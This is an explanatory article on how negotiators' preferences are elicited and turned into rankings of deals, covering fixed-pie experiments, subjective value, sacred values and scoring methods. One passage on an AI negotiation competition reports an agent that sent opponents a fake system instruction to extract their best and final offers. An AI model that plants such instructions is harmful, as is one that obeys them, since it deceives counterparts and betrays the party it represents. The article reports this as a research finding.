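# Eliciting what negotiating parties value and turning it into rankings of possible deals

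## Deals, preferences and why parties have to be asked

Preference elicitation means gathering information, through questions, choices or conversation, about what a person or organisation prefers. A mediator, lawyer or computer program must learn how each side in a negotiation would rank the possible terms before looking for terms acceptable to everyone. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) surveys programs that negotiate, which are already used in electronic commerce and in distributing power on electricity grids. Drawing on earlier work by Baarslag and colleagues, it lists three main obstacles to wider use: the difficulty of eliciting preferences, of winning users' trust, and of performing well over many encounters while preferences change.

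### A rental with twelve deals

Take an invented case. A venue owner and a workshop organiser are negotiating a rental. Each of them is a party, meaning a person or organisation whose agreement the deal needs. Either could send an agent, a person or program that negotiates on the party's behalf. Three issues, or matters to be settled, are open between them:

- the price, which can be 900, 1,200 or 1,500 euros;
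- the length, which can be two or three days;
- the garden, which can stay closed or be open for planting.

An issue's options are the possible ways of settling it. A deal consists of one option for every issue, for example 1,200 euros, two days, garden closed. The deal space is the set of all deals, and its size is the product of the numbers of options, here 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

The owner wants a high price, a short rental and a closed garden, and the organiser wants the reverse on all three. Each could guess this much about the other, but it doesn't determine most of how either ranks the possible deals. For example, it doesn't show whether the owner would rather have 1,500 euros with people planting in her garden or 1,200 euros without them. Only her preference order, which is her ranking of whole deals, includes that comparison.

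In the standard theory, as Vente and colleagues set it out, a preference order covers every pair of deals and allows ties. Real parties' orders often have gaps. An organiser who has never thought about whether a third day is worth 300 euros has an incomplete order, which is different from being indifferent. A ten-euro discount on one of two deals would settle the choice if he were exactly indifferent between them, but it may not if he hasn't made up his mind.

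A scoring function (economists say "utility function") gives each deal a number, higher for deals the party prefers. Formally, $u(x) \geq u(y)$ exactly when the party likes deal $x$ at least as much as deal $y$. If the owner multiplied all her scores by ten, her ranking and choices would stay the same, but she would seem to gain ten times as much from each deal. A score of 80 for the owner and 40 for the organiser is therefore no evidence that the owner did better. Vente and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers when they discuss how to measure the success of negotiating programs. Most systems also simplify the function by using additive scoring, which adds up separate points for each issue.

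Each party also has a fallback, which is what it is left with if there is no agreement. Fisher and Ury, in their influential handbook *Getting to Yes*, called this the BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. According to *A win. win situation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, they saw it as a negotiator's greatest source of power. Suppose a choir would take the owner's hall for the same weekend, and the organiser could use a school gymnasium with no garden. The owner would then refuse 900 euros for three days with the garden open, and the organiser would refuse 1,500 euros for two days with the garden closed. If each refuses only that one deal, ten of the twelve remain.

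Some of the ten deals are wasteful. Suppose the two have provisionally settled on 1,200 euros for two days with the garden closed. The organiser's workshop is about planting, and he would gladly pay 300 euros more to have the garden. The owner minds the planting, but the extra 300 euros would more than make up for it. Moving to 1,500 euros for two days with the garden open would therefore make both better off. A change of deal that makes at least one party better off and none worse off is called a Pareto improvement. A deal is Pareto optimal if no such change is possible, and finding one is the usual minimum aim of a search for agreement.

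### Positions and interests

Asked what she wanted, the owner might well answer "the garden stays closed". That is a position, a demand about the outcome. Fisher and Ury advised looking behind positions to interests, the reasons a party makes its demands. The LitCharts study guide to *Getting to Yes* retells their parable of two men quarrelling over a library window. One wants it open for fresh air, and the other wants it shut to avoid the draught. The librarian opens a window in the next room, a solution she found by attending to their "needs, desires, concerns, and fears", which is what the book means by interests.

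This distinction affects elicitation in two ways. A position identifies a party's favourite option but not how they rank the others, so a mediator who records only "garden closed" cannot tell whether the owner would give way for 50 euros, for 300 or not for any sum. Learning the parties' interests can also change the deal space. Suppose the owner wants the garden closed because an earlier group dug up her roses. A third garden option, planting in tubs on the terrace, might then suit both parties, and adding it would raise the number of deals from 12 to 18. A mediator who knew only the two positions, however precisely stated, would not think of the tubs.

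However, knowing a party's interest is not enough to rank the deals. Wanting to protect the roses is a reason against the open garden, but the owner still has to say how much that matters compared with money or a shorter rental.

### Why nobody can rank the deals by hand

With twelve deals, the parties could do without any method. The owner could write each deal on a card and put the cards in order, which would settle all 66 pairwise comparisons. Commercial negotiations have more issues, and the number of deals is the product of the number of options on each issue. Ten issues with five options each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 deals. A party who read one deal every ten seconds without stopping would need a little over three years to read them all, and there would be about 48 trillion pairs to compare.

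So any usable ranking of a large space of deals comes from a few answers and a rule that extends them to deals nobody has looked at, and both the answers and the rule can be wrong.

### Trading across issues

Elicitation is most valuable when it uncovers a difference in priorities. If two parties want opposite things on two issues but each cares more about a different issue, each can give way on the one that matters less to it and gain on the other. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. In the rental, suppose the talks have reached 1,200 euros for three days with the garden closed. The owner would have to turn away another booking for the third day, which bothers her more than planting would. The organiser likes the third day but needs the garden. If they drop the third day and open the garden, both are better off at the same price.

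To propose that swap, the organiser has to know that the owner minds the third day more than the planting, not just that she objects to both.

In *When less is more*, Arnold and O'Connor ran a classroom exercise in which pairs of students negotiated a class trip, one representing technology students and the other entrepreneurship students. The simpler version had three issues with five options each, and each negotiator received a private table of points.

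| Issue | Points for the technology side | Points for the entrepreneurship side |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites to visit | 800 for five sites, falling to 0 for thirteen | 100 for thirteen sites, falling to 0 for five |
| Mix of businesses | 100 for mix E, falling to 0 for mix A | 800 for mix A, falling to 0 for mix E |
| Type of assignment | 400 for a journal, falling to 0 for an analysis | 400 for an analysis, falling to 0 for a journal |

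If the two sides meet in the middle on everything, each gets 400 + 50 + 200 = 650 points. If the technology side gets its five sites, the entrepreneurship side gets mix A, and they meet in the middle only on the assignment, each gets 800 + 0 + 200 = 1,000 points.

The compromise yields 1,300 points in total and the trade yields 2,000. The technology negotiator would miss this difference if she assumed that every point she gains is a point the other side loses. She would then believe that every possible deal yields 1,300 points in total and that the two sides can only negotiate over how to divide them, so she would have no reason to look for a deal with a higher total or to ask the other side anything.

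### The fixed-pie experiments

People do make this assumption. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies of what negotiators believe about each other's interests and how those beliefs affect the result. According to Drake (1995), in *To Err is Human*, the researchers had 180 people negotiate the sale of a car, with four issues (financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate) and five options for each. Financing and delivery carried the larger payoffs for one side, colour and tax for the other, so both could gain by trading concessions. The researchers asked each negotiator at the start, after five minutes and at the end to estimate the other's payoff for every option. If a seller's payoffs for financing ran from zero to 4,000 dollars, and the seller guessed that the buyer's ran from 4,000 down to zero in the same steps, the seller was treating the negotiation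 as a fixed pie.

Thompson and Hastie found that most negotiators arrived expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. (Drake's retelling is stronger, saying that "nearly all" made this error.) Those who held on to the belief made more demands, used more pressure tactics and earned less. Many others corrected it, mostly within the first few minutes, and those who corrected it early earned more than those who did so late. Thompson and Hastie's companion chapter, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), reports that the errors people brought with them did not predict how well they did, but the errors they still held after five minutes did, so the mistake does little harm if something corrects it early.

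Thompson and Hastie also found a separate error, in which the parties want the same thing on an issue and fail to notice. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, gives the example of a company that wants better-trained staff it can deploy flexibly, and employees who want the training for job security. Each side expects the other to resist, and they settle for less training than either wanted. In an eight-issue simulation by Thompson that Bazerman describes, the two sides had identical preferences on two issues, yet 39% of pairs missed the shared favourite on at least one of them. In the 1990 experiments this error appeared to be unrelated to the fixed-pie assumption, so correcting one may well leave the other in place. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and called agreements that result from this error pervasive.

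Later work supports the general finding but complicates it. Arnold and O'Connor did not replicate the earlier study exactly, but they measured accuracy in much the same way, asking 312 students after the bargaining to fill in the other side's points. Some pairs negotiated the three issues above. Others negotiated seven, with the points set so that the maximum, the compromise and the best trade were worth the same as before. Pairs with seven issues did worse. Their guesses were wrong by an average of 3,459 points, compared with 2,984 for three issues, and their average result was 737 points, compared with 789. Both results were well below the 1,000 points that the best trade would have given. According to the payoff tables, a student who wrote down the mirror image of her own table would have been wrong by 3,500 points in either version. After up to half an hour of talk, the seven-issue negotiators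 were on average hardly more accurate than that, although other kinds of bad guess could also produce an average error of this size.

The number of parties also matters. Across three studies, Weingart and colleagues (2020) found in *The “Fixed” Pie Perception and Strategy in Dyadic versus Multiparty Negotiations* that people negotiating in larger groups held weaker fixed-pie beliefs than people negotiating in pairs, and did more to look for joint gains.

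Negotiators mostly do not ask each other what matters most, even though talking could correct the error. Drake cites a 1991 review by Thompson in which negotiators spent less than a tenth of their bargaining time exchanging information, even when told that the other side's priorities might differ. Thompson's explanation is that people who believe interests are opposed expect to learn nothing by asking. Mistrust is another plausible cause. Yet in the same work, joint results improved significantly even when only one of the two negotiators gave or sought information.

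In Thompson's *They saw a negotiation* (1995), neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to spot compatible interests. Greater involvement made partisan observers less accurate and neutral observers more accurate. These findings are a good part of the case for having someone other than the negotiators ask the parties what they value.

In all these experiments, the researchers gave each participant a table of points, so the participants knew their own preferences exactly and had to discover only the other side's. The owner and the organiser have no such table, so whoever helps them has to find out what each of them wants, and each may be working that out for the first time.

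### From answers to a deal

The work has four steps. Someone asks each party what it wants and why, then records the answers as bare scores or in a thick model of value, a structured record that keeps reasons and context. Compiling turns that record into a preference order or a scoring function over the deal space. A person or program then searches the space for a deal that both parties prefer to their fallbacks and that has no Pareto improvement. Mistakes in the earlier steps carry over into the search. If the owner is wrongly recorded as minding the planting more than the third day, even a flawless search will miss the swap that would have pleased both parties.

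## What negotiators care about besides the terms of the deal

The terms of a deal cover what the parties will do, but not how they treated each other while negotiating. Suppose the owner and the organiser settle on 1,500 euros for two days with the garden open. In one version, the organiser asks about the owner's roses and they work out the price together. In another, he talks over her, hints at bad reviews and tells her to take it or leave it. A scoring function over deals gives both versions the same score because the terms are the same. But the owner may feel very differently about them, and that could affect whether she signs, how helpful she is during the two days and whether she rents to him again.

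*What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) calls the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation its subjective value, and introduces a questionnaire to measure it, the Subjective Value Inventory. Researchers had mostly treated these consequences as secondary. The paper cites a review of the decade to 2002 in which only 16% of negotiation studies measured participants' perceptions or attitudes as an outcome.

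### Building the Subjective Value Inventory

Curhan and colleagues began by asking 103 people what had mattered to them in past negotiations, according to the manuscript they submitted to the journal. The participants were 43 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 32 members of the public around Boston, and 28 union and management negotiators. They each recalled one business and one personal negotiation from the past year, listed everything that had mattered in each one, and rated each item's importance from 1 to 7. People listed between four and five items per negotiation. Coders sorted the items into 20 categories, including money, delivery times, respect, saving face and religious duty.

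Terms of the agreement made up almost half of the items participants listed. But half of the participants listed no terms, and those who did rated them about as important as everything else (5.38 against 5.31 in business negotiations). Experience seemed to matter too, as the union and management negotiators brought up trust in 16% of the negotiations they described, compared with 5% for the students and under 2% for the members of the public.

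The importance ratings are weaker evidence than they look. People rated only what they had just said mattered to them, so a low average was unlikely for anything. Some averages are also based on very few answers. An admission of wrongdoing averaged 6.6 in business negotiations, well above money, but it made up only about five of the roughly 900 items (0.5%). The lists of what mattered to people are more informative, because people who weren't given a researcher's table of points named many things that such a table would leave out.

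To find out how the 20 categories fit together, Curhan and his co-authors printed two examples of each on cards and asked 15 members of Harvard's Program on Negotiation to sort the 40 cards into piles. The researchers treated two cards as more similar the more often the specialists put them in the same pile. A cluster analysis, which groups similar items, produced four factors. The researchers then drafted 66 questions, tested them on 141 business students and kept the best four for each factor.

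| Factor | What it covers | One of its four questions, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental outcome | Feelings about what one got | Are you satisfied with the balance between your outcome and theirs? |
| Self | Pride, competence, acting on one's principles | Did you lose face? |
| Process | Being heard, and how fair and easy the talks were | Did the other side listen to your concerns? |
| Relationship | Trust, and prospects for future dealings | Did the talks lay a good foundation for a future relationship? |

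This structure best fitted answers from another 272 students when the researchers treated process and relationship as two parts of a broader factor, rapport. People's scores on the two correlated at 0.83, so they are hard to tell apart in practice. Answers to the questions about the self were the least consistent with one another, perhaps because feeling competent and feeling that one has behaved decently are different things.

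### What good feelings predict

In the last of the four studies, 104 master's students at MIT negotiated a sale of recycling equipment with randomly assigned partners in an exercise scored in points, then filled in the inventory. Students who won more points were only slightly more satisfied with their outcome (a correlation of 0.25), and their points were not significantly related to how they felt about themselves, the process or the relationship. This makes sense because negotiators rarely learn what the other side would have accepted, so they have to judge their success by impression.

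Weeks later, the students rated their earlier partners as possible teammates for an exercise that counted towards their grade. With points held constant, a student whose subjective value was one standard deviation higher rated the partner 0.42 standard deviations higher. The effect of points was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Subjective value also predicted whether students wanted the partner as a business contact, while students who had won more points were, if anything, less keen. However, four of the sixteen questions ask directly about the partner or the relationship, so part of this result is that students who liked their partner still did weeks later. The model also left 85% of the variation in teammate ratings unexplained.

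Good feelings about a negotiation may have economic value. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) reports on a negotiation run in two rounds. People who came out of the first round with higher subjective value did better in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results.

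Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, followed people from job-offer negotiations into the jobs. Those who had felt better about the negotiation were more satisfied with their pay and their work a year later, and less inclined to leave. The economic terms they had won had no apparent effect on these outcomes. A pleasant negotiation may be an early sign of a good job rather than a cause of it, since an employer who negotiates considerately is probably also good to work for.

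Subjective value is no substitute for knowing how a party ranks the terms. Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who focused on ambitious targets earned more but felt worse about it. They also warn against simply drawing people's attention to their feelings. They describe an experiment by Conlon and Hunt in which participants who saw the value of each outcome as smiling or frowning faces instead of numbers became more emotionally involved, took longer and failed to agree more often. A mediator who asks the parties how they feel about each option could conceivably have the same effect.

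### Warmth between programs

Subjective value may be a matter of feelings, so Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues tested whether it still matters when both sides send programs. In a competition in February 2025, people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for agents running on a language model, and the agents met in more than 180,000 negotiations. They haggled over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, as Walsh describes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed, the value it created jointly, its efficiency and the impression it left on its counterpart. They measured that impression by having the opposing program answer the Subjective Value Inventory.

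Agents instructed to be warm generally did better than cold or ruthless ones. The ruthless agents sometimes got good terms when they reached a deal, but more of their negotiations ended without one. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives two examples. An agent called "The Art of the Deal" was told to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on deals reached, value claimed, value created, and the counterpart's subjective value.

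Besides warmth, deception also worked. One of the agents that claimed the most value sent its opponents a fake system instruction that told them to list their offers, from opening to best and final, and promised that the agent would not see the answers. The opponents that were fooled rated the agent near the bottom for subjective value.

The competition shows only an association, because the organisers did not assign warmth to agents at random, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and newer models may react differently to rudeness. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it has to keep negotiating however it is treated.

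It is also unclear whose value the inventory measured. A program's report that its counterpart listened is not evidence that the person it negotiates for cares about being heard. That person may never see the conversation. Yet the tone of the talks still affected whether there was a deal, which creates a risk for whoever sends the agent. If the owner's agent walks out because of how the organiser's agent behaves, the owner could lose a deal that she would have preferred to renting to the choir.

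### Offers that make things worse

A table of points can leave out people's concerns about how they reach a deal. It can also misrepresent how they value the terms themselves, if the scoring lets enough money make up for anything. Some people hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for material benefits, however large.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested what happens when someone proposes such a trade. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each person reacted to hypothetical peace deals in one of three versions, which the researchers assigned at random. All three contained the same painful concession. The second added a material benefit, and the third added a concession by the other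 side over something sacred to it. These are two of the six sets of deals:

| Version | Settlers | Palestinian students |
|---|---|---|
| Concession alone | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank, and there are two states | Palestinians recognise the Jewish people's sacred and historic right to Israel, and there are two states |
| With a material benefit | The United States also pays Israel 1 billion dollars a year for 100 years | Israel also pays Palestine 1 billion dollars a year for 10 years |
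| With a symbolic concession | Palestinians also give up any claim to their right of return | Israel also recognises the Palestinians' right to a state and apologises for all wrongs done to them |

Everyone in the samples disliked the basic concession, but some ruled it out whatever the benefit to their people. The researchers called this group moral absolutists. Moral absolutists made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and about 80% of the refugees.

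The material benefit reduced opposition among people who merely disliked the concession. Absolutists, however, reported more anger and disgust at the deal with the benefit than at the deal without it, and more support for violent opposition to it. This was true of absolutists in all three groups, and it made little difference whether the benefit was money or a promise of life free from violence.

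Symbolic concessions reduced the absolutists' hostility. Compared with the plain deal, the odds of intense anger and disgust among the students were about half as high, the odds of intense support for a violent response among the settlers were a quarter as high, and the odds of feeling joy at the news of a suicide attack among the refugees were about half as high. Ginges and colleagues report reduced support for violence among settlers and refugees but not among students, so the result is less uniform than the one for money. They also checked whether a concession from the other side might work by making peace look more achievable, but it did not seem to raise people's confidence that the deal would succeed.

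### Conviction or bargaining posture

These people may only have been exaggerating their objections to get a better offer. A party can gain by misstating what it values, and a seller might naturally say "this is not for sale." Ginges and colleagues acknowledge a related objection from earlier laboratory work. The participants, mostly North American students, reacted with outrage to proposed trades but gave up their commitments fairly easily. Some researchers concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred" and that people abandon them once keeping them requires a large enough sacrifice.

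The backfire is the best evidence against this. Someone holding out for more money should be less hostile to a deal that offers more, but the absolutists were more hostile. They were also answering a survey, not negotiating. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast their random surveys of three publics with the usual reliance on college student volunteers. An ordinary refugee or settler answering a survey has much less to gain from posturing than a minister at the negotiating table, although people in a long conflict may well want a pollster to record that they cannot be bought.

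But the experiments can't show that the absolutists would have rejected every possible offer. The deals were hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by refusing them. In one version the benefit was 1,000 dollars a year for each Palestinian family for ten years, and a family that found this insulting might still have considered a hundred times as much. People could also be holding out for recognition instead of money. In 2006 the Hamas spokesman Ghazi Hamad told an interviewer that Israel should apologise for 1948, and that the two sides could then talk about negotiating over the right of return. Ginges and colleagues quote this as a sign of how much an apology can matter, but it may also have been an opening demand.

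Later studies have extended the finding without settling this. In a passage reproduced in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports backfire effects from work with Palestinians, Israelis, Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. The effects occurred with religious issues, such as Jerusalem and Shariah law, and with issues that were not religious at first, such as Iran's nuclear programme. The range of places and issues is wide, but this is not independent confirmation, because Atran is describing research by the same core group.

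Either way, someone eliciting preferences faces much the same risk. The most direct way to compare two issues is to ask a party how much money would make up for giving way on one of them. If she holds that issue sacred, the question may sound like an attempt to buy her off. The experiments tested offers, not questions, so we can only guess how much this happens, but the risk is a reason to ask first whether there is anything she would not trade.

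### What can become a term

Some of these concerns, such as wanting an apology, can be added to a deal as issues. Suppose the group that dug up the owner's roses was one of the organiser's own. Adding an issue with two options, a written apology or none, raises the number of possible deals from 12 to 24, and the owner can rank them like any others. An open garden is already an issue, even though the organiser's reasons for wanting it may have nothing to do with money. Other concerns can't be made into issues. The parties can't select "he listened to me" as an option, because any of the 24 deals could be reached whether or not he listened.

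Similarly, the specialists who sorted the cards for Curhan and colleagues put "party admits to its wrongdoing" under outcomes, close to winning and getting one's way, and "party feels counterpart is listening" under process.

The difference can be put in symbols. Let $x$ be a deal and $h$ the history of the talks that led to it. How content the owner is afterwards depends on both, so it is some function $v(x, h)$, whereas a scoring function $u(x)$ takes only the deal into account. In the simplest case the two parts add up:

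$$v(x, h) = u(x) + w(h)$$

Rudeness then makes every deal with the organiser worse by the same amount, so her ranking of those deals is still correct. But each deal is now less attractive relative to her fallback, renting to the choir, which doesn't involve him. If 1,200 euros for two days with the garden closed is only slightly better for her than the choir, an insulting remark could make her refuse it. A program with a perfect record of her preferences over terms would not have predicted that refusal.

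In other cases the history changes the ranking itself. If the organiser offers her 300 euros in a way that suggests her roses are for sale, she may mind the open garden more than before, and $u$ is then out of date.

The sacred-values experiments involve a different problem, because the payment was a term of the deal and its effect depended on the other terms. Additive scoring gives a payment the same points in every deal, so it cannot represent a person who welcomes 1 billion dollars in general but is angrier about giving up Jerusalem when the money is offered in return. Any ranking for that person has to allow some trade-offs to be ruled out entirely.

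An apology is only partly a term of the deal. The owner can score the written words, but if she got them by taking 300 euros off the price, she may not believe them, and then they are worth little to her. So when a party asks for something like respect, the interviewer has to find out what would count as respect. If the owner wants the apology in writing, or the right to inspect the garden each evening, these are issues with options she can score. If she wants the organiser to stop interrupting her, that is an instruction for the mediator or the organiser's agent, who needs it before the talks begin.

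## Scoring the issues in advance, and how accurate the scores are

Once the parties have settled on the issues and options, the usual way to build a scoring function is to ask each party for numbers before the talks begin, a method called direct rating. Most negotiation support systems (programs that help people prepare and conduct negotiations) rely on it. It is quick and requires only addition, but people still make mistakes with it, and a series of experiments has measured how many.

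Suppose that in the rental example, the organiser has since promised to keep his group away from the roses and to leave the new flower beds behind, so the owner would now like the garden open. The other booking for the third day has also fallen through, so she now only slightly prefers a two-day rental. She still wants a high price, and the organiser's preferences haven't changed.

### Direct rating step by step

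*The MARS Approach in the Verbal and Holistic Evaluation of the Negotiation* (Górecka, Roszkowska and Wachowicz, 2016) describes a procedure that starts from a list of the issues and the options for each. The party divides 100 points among the issues, and an issue's share is its weight. Within each issue, the best option gets the full weight, the worst gets 0, and the party scores the others in between. A deal's score is the sum of the points for its options.

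The owner gives 50 points to the price, 10 to the length and 40 to the garden. The organiser gives 40, 35 and 25. These are their points for each option:

| Issue | Option | Owner | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 900 euros | 0 | 40 |
| | 1,200 euros | 30 | 20 |
| | 1,500 euros | 50 | 0 |
| Length | two days | 10 | 0 |
| | three days | 0 | 35 |
| Garden | closed | 0 | 0 |
| | open | 40 | 25 |

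As a formula, the score of a deal $d$ is

$$v(d) = \sum_i w_i \, s_i(d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the option that the deal contains for issue $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that issue, and $s_i$ runs from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best. The owner's 30 points for 1,200 euros are a weight of 50 times an option score of 0.6. For the deal at 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open, her total is 30 + 0 + 40 = 70 and the organiser's is 20 + 35 + 25 = 80. (As before, this doesn't mean that the organiser does better out of it.)

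Systems usually score prices between the listed ones along a straight line. At 1,350 euros, halfway between 1,200 and 1,500, the owner would get 40 points.

Direct rating needs few answers. In the earlier example, with ten issues and five options each, a party can score every deal with 40 numbers: ten weights, plus ratings for the three intermediate options on each issue. It can also score its fallback and turn down any deal that scores lower. Górecka and colleagues point out that this is more flexible than setting a minimum for every issue, because good terms elsewhere can make up for a poor price.

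### Preferential independence

Adding up points assumes preferential independence, meaning that a party's preferences over some of the issues don't depend on how the others turn out. This follows from the formula. Suppose the owner compares 1,500 euros for three days with 1,200 euros for two days, and the garden has the same status $g$ in both deals. She prefers the first if

$$v_{\text{price}}(1500) + v_{\text{length}}(3) + v_{\text{garden}}(g) > v_{\text{price}}(1200) + v_{\text{length}}(2) + v_{\text{garden}}(g)$$

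where each $v$ stands for the points in the table. The garden term is the same on both sides and cancels. With the garden closed her totals are 50 and 40, and with it open they are 90 and 80. She has to prefer the first deal either way, and by the same margin.

The value of a third day to the organiser may depend on whether he gets the garden, but his table gives him 35 points for it either way. If he wants the extra day only for planting, then with the garden closed he would rather pay 900 euros for two days than 1,200 for three. With the garden open, he might prefer the longer rental. No set of separate points for price, length and garden can represent both choices, so he needs a different kind of scoring function. A mediator can check for this by asking about the same trade twice, once with the garden open and once with it closed.

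### Why a weight depends on the range of options

A weight should measure how much the party gains when an issue goes from its worst option to its best. The question "How important is the price to you?" therefore has no definite answer until the owner knows how far the price can move. A difference of 600 euros may matter more to her than the garden, but a difference of 20 euros surely doesn't.

Decision analysts therefore often use swing weighting. The owner imagines the worst deal for her on every issue, which is 900 euros for three days with the garden closed. If she could improve just one issue to its best option, she would choose the price, so that swing gets 100. She then rates the other swings against it, giving 80 to opening the garden and 20 to cutting the rental to two days. The three ratings add up to 200, so she halves them to get weights of 50, 40 and 10.

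Now suppose the organiser rules out 900 euros, leaving only 1,200 and 1,500. By the owner's original points, the price swing is now worth 20 instead of 50. The garden is still worth 40 and the length 10, so the new weights, scaled to add up to 100, are about 29 for the price, 57 for the garden and 14 for the length. But if she has decided that price is "the most important issue", she may leave its weight at 50. She would then score 1,500 euros for two days with the garden closed at 60, and 1,200 euros for two days with the garden open at 50. Her original points put those deals at 60 and 80, so leaving the weight at 50 reverses her ranking of them.

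Direct rating, as used in Inspire and similar systems, doesn't require parties to consider swings. They weight the issues before they rate the options, so a careful party has to keep the options in mind while dividing the 100 points.

### Working backwards from a ranking of deals

Instead of giving points, a party can rank a few whole deals and leave the points to a computer. The best-known method of this kind is UTA, from the French *utilités additives*. Suppose the owner ranks three deals, best first:

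1. 1,200 euros, two days, garden open
2. 1,500 euros, two days, garden closed
3. 900 euros, three days, garden open

Let $p$ and $P$ be her unknown points for 1,200 and 1,500 euros, $t$ her points for two days and $g$ her points for the open garden. Her ranking then requires

$$p + t + g > P + t > g$$

with $0 \le p \le P$ and $P + t + g = 100$. A linear program, which is a standard method of optimising under constraints like these, searches for points that satisfy them. Because people's rankings are not always consistent, the program allows each ranked deal $a$ an error $e(a)$. For every deal $a$ that the party placed just above a deal $b$, it requires

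$$v(a) + e(a) \ge v(b) + e(b) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a small minimum gap, and it makes the total size of the errors as small as possible. If the total is zero, the points reproduce the ranking exactly. If it isn't, either the party made a slip or its preferences aren't additive.

The owner's original points fit her ranking, giving the three deals 80, 60 and 40. A second set, with 15 points for 1,200 euros, 45 for 1,500, 20 for two days and 35 for the garden, also fits, giving them 70, 65 and 35. The two sets give different results for deals she hasn't ranked. With her original points, 1,200 euros for three days with the garden open beats 1,500 euros for two days with the garden closed by 70 to 60, but with the second set it loses by 50 to 65. Asking her to compare those two deals would rule out one of the sets, so a UTA system does better when someone chooses the deals to ask about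 carefully, or chooses each one based on the answers so far.

Górecka and colleagues propose MARS (Measuring Attractiveness near Reference Situations), a method that doesn't ask the party for any numbers. The party compares deals that are each ideal except on one issue. For example, the owner might compare 1,200 euros for two days with the garden open and 1,500 euros for two days with the garden closed. She decides which concession she would find easier and says in words how large the difference is, such as "weak" or "strong". An algorithm then converts these judgements into points. Because she never states a weight, the method avoids the error of stating one without thinking of the range.

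People may prefer this, since 57% of decision-makers used words or descriptive labels when researchers let them choose how to express their preferences. But people can be comfortable with a method that gives inaccurate results, and with an ordinary party there is nothing to check the results against.

### Checking scores against a known answer

Experiments with Inspire avoid this problem by assigning preferences to the participants. Gregory Kersten developed Inspire, the first negotiation support system on the web, in the early 1990s, and universities in many countries have used it for teaching and research. In the most relevant case, a musician called Fado and a broadcasting company called Mosico negotiate a contract covering the number of concerts, the number of new songs, the royalties and the signing bonus. The options on these four issues combine to give 240 possible deals.

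Each student acts as agent for one of the two parties, called the principal, and reads a description of what that principal wants. The description combines text with a picture in which larger shapes stand for more important issues and better options. The student turns the description into points by direct rating and then negotiates online for several days. Because the researchers can measure the shapes, they know roughly what points the student should have given.

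One experiment used circles, with 189 pairs of students negotiating, and another used bars, with 173 pairs. The comparison between the two covers only Fado's agents, whose verbal description was the same in both.

The simpler test, ordinal accuracy, is the share of orderings the agent gets right. There are five orderings, one of the four issues by weight and one of the options within each issue. An agent that gets three right scores 0.6.

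| | Circles | Bars |
|---|---|---|
| Fado's agents analysed | 174 | 161 |
| All five orders right | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Average share of orders right | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Order of the issue weights right | 34.5% | 28% |

More than three-quarters of the agents made at least one mistake, and about 7% got nothing right. The researchers had expected most agents to do well, because it takes no special skill to see that one bar is taller than another. The mistakes seem to cluster in certain agents, because if each order had about a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others, no more than about 12% of agents would have got all five.

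Some errors came from the details of the case. Where the principal's preferences rose or fell steadily, as with the number of concerts, 70–80% of agents had the order right. They did worse on songs, where Fado's ideal number was 14 and anything higher or lower was less good. Agents had the most trouble with the weights. Fado considered two of the issues equally important, so an agent who gave one of them a single extra point counted as wrong. When the researchers reanalysed the circles experiment and ignored differences of up to five points between those two issues, the share of agents with the weights in the wrong order fell from 66% to 46%. Inspire also listed the last two issues in a different order from the description, and some agents may not have noticed.

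Mosico's agents had no such tie. In the circles experiment, 39% of them got all five orders right, a higher share than among Fado's agents.

### When the order is right but the points are wrong

An agent can rank the issues, and the options within each issue, in the same order as the principal and still misrepresent which deals the principal prefers. Suppose the owner's agent gives the price 70 points, the garden 20 and the length 10, and gives 1,200 euros 42 points, the same 60% of the maximum as in the owner's table. The issues and options are still in the right order. But the agent scores 1,500 euros for two days with the garden closed at 80, and 1,200 euros for two days with the garden open at 72, while the owner scores these deals at 60 and 80.

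The researchers therefore also measured cardinal accuracy, or how close the points were. They added up the differences in the weights and then the differences in the shape of the option scores within each issue:

$$CI = \sum_i \left| w_i^P - w_i^A \right| + \sum_i w_i^P \sum_k \left| s_i^P(k) - s_i^A(k) \right|$$

$P$ marks the principal's scores, $A$ marks the agent's, and $k$ runs over the options of issue $i$. The owner's agent has misplaced 20 points on the price and 20 on the garden, for a total of 40. If the agent had also scored 1,200 euros at half the maximum instead of 60%, that would add 50 × 0.1 = 5 points. Measuring the shape separately avoids counting a wrong weight again for every option in the issue.

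In both experiments, agents who got more of the orders right also had more accurate points. Those who got all five right did better with bars than with circles. For the other agents, whether bars or circles worked better depends on how one measures a circle.

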